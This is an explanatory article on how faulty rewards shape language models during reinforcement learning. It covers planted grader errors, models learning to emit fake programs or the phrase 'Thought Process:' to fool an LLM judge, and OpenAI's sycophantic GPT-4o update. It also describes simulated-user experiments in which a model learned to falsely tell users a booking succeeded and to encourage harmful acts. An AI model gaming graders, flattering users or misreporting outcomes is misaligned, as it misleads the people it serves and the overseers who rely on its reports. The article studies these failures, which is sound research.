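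In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and give a final number, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so training must have strengthened some general way of responding to a maths instruction. Mao and colleagues concede that the model may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already give.

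The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reproduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from random rewards with 100 maths prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, random rewards hardly changed the model's score on the MATH benchmark and lowered its score on AMC, a set of competition problems. With 100 maths prompts, the score of a version of OLMo 3 on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge barely suffered. The two sets of prompts differ in size and repetition as well as variety, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most.

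None of the three explanations covers all the results. Clipping doesn't explain the gains that occurred without it, contamination doesn't explain gains on new problems, and the count of correct answers doesn't explain why two models responded differently to identical training. The results are easiest to reconcile if random updates tend to amplify what a model already does, through clipping or by chance, and the score rises only where that behaviour works.

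### Crediting a reward with an improvement

A 21-point gain from a new reward would look like a success if researchers tested it only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that need little or no labelled data. One trains on a single example, and the other uses the model's majority answers to the test questions as the answer key. Both worked on Qwen models but often did nothing for others, so the researchers advise testing a reward on several model families.

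The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends training with spurious rewards as a control. This comparison reduces how much of the gain can be credited to the correct reward, which raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points but beat the coin-toss reward by only 7.7. That difference isn't an exact measure of what correctness contributed, because the two rewards changed the model in different ways. With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Because runs with random rewards vary so much, a control needs several.

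Problems written after a model's training data was collected help show whether its gains come from memory. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder American competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which is newer than all the models in the study, correct rewards were clearly ahead of the others, which changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Testing on new problems can't replace a random-reward control, however, because Mao and colleagues' OLMo models sometimes made large gains on problems they could not have memorised.

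## Grading errors that a model learns to trigger

Random grading errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to trigger an error tied to a particular word or format. In May 2026, Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured the harm this does by adding such errors to an otherwise perfect grader.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate any number of such problems and check the answers exactly. The researchers trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model gave four answers to each of 64 new problems, and the faulty grader's scores were used as the reward. A correct grader also scored the answers, but its scores were used only to measure how many were right.

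The researchers then tested each trained model on 500 further problems. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Grader's error during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
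| Accepts wrong answers that are less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo was still far behind after 500 steps when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting answers in a common layout did little harm, because the models learned to avoid that layout. The errors in the last three rows reward wrong answers that the model can learn to produce. In those runs, accuracy either levelled off too low, which Egashira and colleagues call a *plateau*, or fell, which they call a *collapse*. They saw the same patterns when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds and when they trained a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

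### Two keywords with different effects

When the keyword was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word and then did the arithmetic as usual. Eventually, nearly every answer contained the word and earned a reward of 1. The advantages were then close to zero, so training stalled. Qwen's accuracy stopped at 64.3%, but it solved 90.0% of problems when given 16 attempts at each, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with the correct grader.

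When the keyword was "python", the model learned to write a short program followed by made-up output. In one example, it gave −33.05 as the answer to the sum above; the correct answer is 79.637. Qwen's final score was 0.6%, compared with 20.6% before training and 85.6% after training with a correct grader.

A calculation shows why training would favour the fake programs. Suppose a tenth of the answers contain "python" and are all wrong, while a fifth of the other answers are right. The answers with the keyword earn 1 each and the others earn 0.2 on average, so the overall average is 0.28. A fake program then has an advantage of 0.72, while an honest attempt has an average advantage of −0.08. Training makes honest attempts rarer, even though the correct ones still earn the full reward. Once every answer contains the keyword, all the advantages are zero, so the reward no longer pushes the model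 back towards honest attempts.

Youden's index (J) does not predict this collapse. Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors predicts a systematic loss of ability only when J is negative, and J can't be negative here because the grader never rejects a correct answer.

### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the keywords by their *conditional advantage*. They grade a model's answers correctly, then average the advantages of those that contain the keyword. A positive average means these answers tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same problems.

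For example, if one of four answers is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The conditional advantage is about +0.58 for a phrase that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 for a phrase that appears only in two wrong answers.

To test the idea, the researchers picked 51 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. They then trained OLMo once for each phrase, with a grader that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

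| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with correct answers and lead to a plateau, even if they were uncommon at first. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, when the grader rewarded "reason step by", the model stopped solving problems and repeated the instructions, which contain those words. Less common phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded, and the model learned almost as well as with a correct grader.

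"Let me verify" faded even though the grader rewarded it every time, probably because the push on an answer is proportional to its probability. OLMo's correct answers were nearly three times as common as this phrase at the start, so training strengthened them faster. Once most answers were correct, the average reward was high and the phrase had little advantage left. "Reason step by" started out almost as common as the correct answers.

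Other runs also show that the error matters only if the model writes the keyword and gains more reward by doing so. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so it learned as if the grader made no mistakes. When the grader rewarded the keyword only half the time, the two base models no longer exploited it. At 80%, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the base Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. A correct answer always receives a reward of 1, so solving the problem yields more reward on average once the model's success rate exceeds the rate at which the grader rewards the keyword.

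The phrase experiment doesn't establish a frequency below which an error is safe, because even its less common phrases appeared in at least 5% of answers. Single words also followed the pattern less consistently than three-word phrases, and a time limit ended 18 of the 51 runs early.

### A lower error rate can train a worse model

In the main experiment, a grader that accepted answers close to the correct one led to a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start but trained a worse model, especially with OLMo.

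Egashira and colleagues suggest that a grader that tolerates errors in only one direction pushes the model to err in that direction. If the correct answer is 100 and the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model that makes small mistakes does best by aiming for 100. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, the model does better by aiming for about 105, because a small mistake in either direction still earns the reward.

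Real graders can have similar faults. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four programs that check maths answers and found that one accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The program allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is harmless for small whole numbers but lets 10,001 pass for 10,000. The program accepted 16% of these wrong answers overall, a rate that does not show the sharp threshold. Xin did not train a model with this program.

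False negatives did less damage even when extremely common. Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected every answer in English, so nearly all correct answers earned nothing at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. Models can't always get around false negatives this way. For instance, a model can't learn a subject if the grader rejects every answer in it.

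### A judge that accepted "Thought Process:"

Egashira and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately, but a grader's own flaws can cause a similar collapse. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader. The grader was given each question and a reference answer, and judged whether Qwen2.5-7B's response matched the reference.

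During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions, and 94.26% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were other introductory phrases with no solution. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct. A small KL penalty during training didn't prevent the collapse.

Across five sets of test questions, the judge accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to between 67% and 91% of the questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the response being graded. Consistent with this, removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced its average acceptance of ten empty responses from 87.6% to zero on school maths problems. On a set of open-ended questions, however, the rate fell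 only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

A natural judge doesn't always produce such an obvious collapse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained against a judge that had no reference answers. In three of five runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the share of correct answers did not change significantly. In the other two, approval did not rise significantly either.

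### Tests that accept wrong programs

Programming tests can also reward wrong answers without causing a collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python problems. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps. Zhang *preregistered* the study, fixing the main questions and the standards for answering them before seeing the results.

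The model trained with the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other version. On 292 other problems, where the larger test sets graded both versions, it was only 0.20 points less accurate. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.74 points less accurate to 0.42 points more accurate, well within the limit of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. But training raised accuracy by only about 2 to 3 points, so a loss close to 0.74 points would still be a sizeable part of that gain.

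The model did not learn to exploit the weak tests more often. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang later trained two other models for 800 steps and again found no increase. For one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, the check had roughly a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

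Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main experiment that earned a reward but failed the stricter tests, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests, such as invalid inputs. The 8.37-point gap therefore overstates how much reward went to bad programs.

### Why only one of these errors spread

The phrase "Thought Process:" earned a reward on most questions, so reinforcing it on one question also made it more likely on the others. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem usually doesn't help on another, so the updates had no single trick to reinforce. On the problem that supplied the most wrong programs, all 55 confirmed ones were different. Untrained models also made the same characteristic mistakes on 9 of 11 problems where the tests repeatedly accepted wrong programs. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the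 model already made, without teaching it to trigger grading errors.

The introductory phrase was also much easier to produce than a correct solution, while a wrong program usually had to be a serious attempt to pass any tests. If a correct and an incorrect program both pass, they earn the same reward and advantage, so the update doesn't favour the incorrect one. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every rewarded program failed the stricter tests, which created a real but limited incentive to write wrong code.

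These differences are a plausible explanation, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and training settings. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested the role of starting frequency more directly. It studied 14 kinds of empty or deceptive response that language-model judges may accept, such as a lone curly bracket. The untrained model gave such responses in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and three control runs that started from a model not taught to give them showed no exploitation. The researchers therefore taught the model to produce them at different rates before reinforcement learning began.

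Multiplying how often the model produced each kind of response by how often the judge accepted it gives the share of all answers that earned a reward through that kind of response. A response that makes up 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns rewards on 1.2% of all answers. One that makes up 1% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns them on only 0.9%. The first response the model exploited had the highest product in all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six of them.

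The model exploited the vulnerable judges only when the maths problems were hard for it. Training reinforces a trick more strongly when the model seldom earns a reward without one. On hard problems, the judges accepted about a fifth of its answers, so each accepted trick had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted about two-thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

Higher accuracy did not always make a judge harder to exploit. One judge distinguished ordinary right and wrong answers with 97.9% accuracy but led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate but led to exploitation in only one of three runs. The first judge accepted empty responses much more often, which the test on ordinary answers did not reveal.

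Gupta and Joshi call a grading error *exploitable* if it rewards wrong answers and the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. This definition is hard to use as a warning if researchers decide which errors qualify only after a run has failed. Measurements by Lyu and colleagues make it more useful because they are made before reinforcement learning starts. But they cover only known tricks, and they predict which one the model will exploit first, not which one it will favour later.

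### Alternating with a correct grader

An accurate grader may be impractical to use at every step, so Egashira and colleagues tried using one at only some steps. In the runs that had plateaued, using it once every ten steps kept the model improving, though more slowly than using it at every step. In the "python" runs, the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it took an accurate grader at every second step.

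Even then, the models usually kept producing whatever the faulty grader rewarded. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty grader gave every answer a reward of 1 and its updates had almost no effect. The steps with the correct grader then provided nearly all the useful training, and alternation preserved the models' accuracy.

Repairing a language-model judge is another option. Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on 20,000 extra responses that contained only the first sentence of a solution, all labelled as wrong. These judges rejected nearly all the empty responses in tests, but the researchers did not use them to train a policy. Li and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi survey, did train policies with their own repaired judges. The repair prevented all eight collapses caused by accepting wrong answers, but a new search still found phrases that the repaired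 judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Zhang's study suggests looking for weak programming tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count was a good predictor of which problems would reward wrong programs during training. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of these rewards, though some of the apparent errors came from the stricter tests.

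### Limits of the evidence

The October 2026 review by Gupta and Joshi covers 58 studies. Of these, 46 trained a policy, and all but two of those used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi also warn about the contamination of Qwen2.5-Math.

Several important findings rest on a single random seed or on one combination of policy and judge. The review takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from one controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues. The errors they planted were simpler than those of many real graders, which may make several kinds of mistake that depend on both the question and the answer. The studies also differ too much in their models, training budgets and standards of correctness for Gupta and Joshi to compare effect sizes, so they compare only the direction and type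 of outcome.

There is even less evidence on remedies. Only seven of the studies tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each with one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no defence shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. For agents that carry out long tasks, they found audits of the graders but no studies of what happens when a model trains against the graders' mistakes.

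## User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o update

People who rate a chatbot's answers are graders too, and a model can learn to exploit their biases, such as a liking for flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' ratings to the training reward for an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it praised users and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

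### The release and the withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

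Users complained about the update right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Other replies were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

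OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and also changed the model's use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from three days earlier, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

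The update had done well in most of the checks before release. Its results were generally good on offline tests, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

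Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

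The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If ratings favour flattery, a model that flatters more will score higher on both the reward and the trial. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in experiments that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, which a trial based on ratings and return visits would not have shown.

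### How a minor term changes the direction

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how a secondary signal can change what training reinforces. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.70 on the primary reward and 0.55 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.80. If approval has a share w of the total weight, the combined rewards are

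frank: 0.70(1 − w) + 0.55w = 0.70 − 0.15w

flattering: 0.60(1 − w) + 0.80w = 0.60 + 0.20w

The flattering answer gets a higher reward when 0.35w is greater than 0.10, which means w is above about 0.286, or 29%. The last column of the table assumes that the policy gives each answer half the time.

| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Advantage of flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
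| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.015 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.68 | +0.02 |

At 40%, the primary reward still has most of the weight and scores the frank answer higher, but training now makes flattery more common. The change can be abrupt with GRPO because, if these were the only two answers in a group, dividing by the standard deviation would turn even the smallest lead into advantages of +1 and −1.

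The threshold depends on how far apart the answers are on each signal. Here flattery loses 0.10 on the primary reward and gains 0.25 on approval, so the threshold is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25), or 29%. If the two answers differed by only 0.02 on the primary reward, a weight of about 7% on approval would be enough to favor flattery. A reward term with a small weight therefore has the most influence on questions where the primary reward hardly distinguishes between the answers.

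Adding a second signal weakens the primary one even if the primary signal's weight stays the same. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and engineers add user approval with a weight of 0.4, approval makes up 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, of the total weight.

Two changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. With 20% of the weight on approval, the frank answer leads by 0.03. If another change halved its lead on the primary reward from 0.10 to 0.05, the frank answer would still win without the approval term. With the approval term, the flattering answer would win by 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.01. This may be what happened to GPT-4o, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without the real scores.

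Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result about questions that reveal a user's false belief. If answers that endorse the belief receive more reward on average than answers that correct it, a small amount of optimisation makes endorsement more common. With stronger optimisation, a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average. When the reward is a weighted sum of several rewards, the gap between the two averages is the weighted sum of the gaps for the individual rewards, as in the example.

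They also measured this gap in publicly available reward models. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

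The theory also suggests correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty from every answer that endorses a false belief. In the example with 40% of the weight on approval, a penalty of 0.04 would cancel the flattering answer's lead. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They didn't test the penalty in training, and applying it requires a program that reliably detects agreement. A policy might learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

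### Whether people reward flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of this question. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for the company. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

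They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer, which agreed with the user, above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096.

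Answers that repeated a user's mistake became rarer when the researchers used this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but more common as reinforcement learning optimised Claude 2 against it.

But agreement is often the right response, so counting all of it as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim was sound, across three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used, paid workers imagined themselves as the user. Chatbot Arena contains votes from members of the public who compare chatbots on an open website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred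 the more validating answer than the less validating one.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, whose voters most resemble ChatGPT users giving a thumbs up or down, the preference was much stronger when people made invalid moral claims. It was also stronger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8). Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified agreement could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

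Preferences about personal advice are similarly mixed. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice in three other collections. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. So people seem to reward a gentle manner more consistently than agreement on the substance.

### Training on users' reactions

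Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one scenario, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up to encouragement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct at first gave sensible advice but learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

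When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues did not change. Such targeted behaviour would also be hard to spot in an average over all users.

In another scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips. These results show how a model can behave when trained on such ratings, but not how often real people would give them.

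In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real reactions from users of Meta's chatbot, who can put a heart, called a Love reaction, on a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and varying only the weight on the predicted Love reactions.

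| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The Love figures come from a trial in which each version answered at least a million prompts. The largest increase raised the Love rate only from about 0.10% to 0.13% of messages. The helpfulness score dropped by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' statement that helpfulness was maintained.

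The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also learned to end conversations, because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes kept saying goodbye while the user was still typing.

Because only one weight changed, this experiment gives much better evidence about cause and effect than the GPT-4o episode. It still differs from the invented example because each reward had its own set of prompts, and the three signals competed for the model's shared parameters instead of adding up on each answer. The experiment also measured tone, not sycophancy, but the researchers found that their Love reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it could have done little to discourage pleasant but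 false answers.

### How much the ratings explain

OpenAI has published no comparable test for GPT-4o. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, it would have to train the model with and without that signal, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the two versions flatter users. In the longer of its posts, OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write more definitely that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, but they report no measurements either.

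Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI said that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models under other conditions and found that placing a description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. A model with better access to its memories might therefore flatter more even if its reward had not changed.

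Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored dated from late March and was also too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it for its gains in maths, science and coding. The signal added in April can't explain this earlier flattery. However, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings in its first post as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so earlier versions may also have learned from them in some form.

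Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three openly documented models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

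Earlier findings also conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that large models in a 2022 study agreed with users before any training on human feedback, while OpenAI's untuned models hardly did so in a 2023 test.

Yang and colleagues' result is a good reason not to blame user ratings for all sycophancy, but it is less relevant to GPT-4o. Their models learned from comparisons between prepared answers, not from a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers also traced the source of a model's overall level of sycophancy, whereas GPT-4o's sycophancy increased suddenly between two versions in April 2025, long after its early training had ended. User ratings remain a plausible cause of that increase, and Han and colleagues' experiment makes them more plausible, but OpenAI's published evidence doesn't show how much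 they contributed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback, but it did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Most of the other changes concerned testing. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

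In August 2025 GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card, which describes its safety tests, that the main version did nearly three times better than GPT-4o on an offline test of sycophancy. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These figures show that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy, but they don't show which of its changes reduced it.

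Some users found the new model cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

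## A reward for playful style and ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why ChatGPT had begun to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. One of the training rewards, designed to encourage a playful style under a single optional setting, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. The habit then appeared under other settings, and later in a model that OpenAI never released with that setting. OpenAI published better evidence about this habit than about GPT-4o's flattery a year earlier, because it never showed how much users' ratings had contributed to the flattery.

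OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user quoted ChatGPT writing about "legal goblins" and about exclusions hidden "like little goblins".

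ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions to every conversation. The "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate of all the other settings together:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

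The instructions explain part of this difference, since they called for playful language. But goblin mentions under Nerdy had also grown about fortyfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and OpenAI suspected that something in training had caused the increase.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to search the model's answers from reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

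These comparisons were between answers to the same task, which matters because some tasks tend to produce both fantasy creatures and high scores. An average across all tasks could therefore link the two even if mentioning goblins didn't affect the reward. The training update also usually compares answers to the same question. Suppose two of eight answers mention a goblin and score 0.80, while the other six score 0.72. The average is 0.74, so the goblin answers have an advantage of +0.06 and the others −0.02. Training then makes goblins more common, even though all eight answers are good.

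This resembles the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues calculated for their keywords, but OpenAI took the scores from the suspect reward instead of a correct grader.

The audit doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and those may have raised the score. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such test. The distinction hardly matters for the growth of the habit, because a positive advantage makes the whole answer more likely, including any goblins in it. OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets it audited, how large the difference in scores was, or whether the reward came from a model trained on human choices or another kind of judge.

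The reward may have scored each individual answer correctly. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The metaphor becomes tiresome when it recurs across many conversations, and a reward that scores one answer at a time, as most do, can't account for that repetition.

### From the Nerdy prompt to the others

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To see whether the habit spread to responses without those instructions, it tracked goblin and gremlin mentions during training, both with and without them. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

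A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made under one prompt can change its answers under another. If mentioning a goblin is treated as a single choice, and training adds 2.3 to that choice's raw score under every prompt, the softmax function multiplies the odds of a goblin by about ten everywhere. If 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers mentioned goblins before training, about 9% and 0.1% would afterwards. The relative growth is nearly the same, but almost all of the new goblins appear under Nerdy. OpenAI's finding about training is therefore compatible with the heavy concentration of goblin mentions under Nerdy in ChatGPT.

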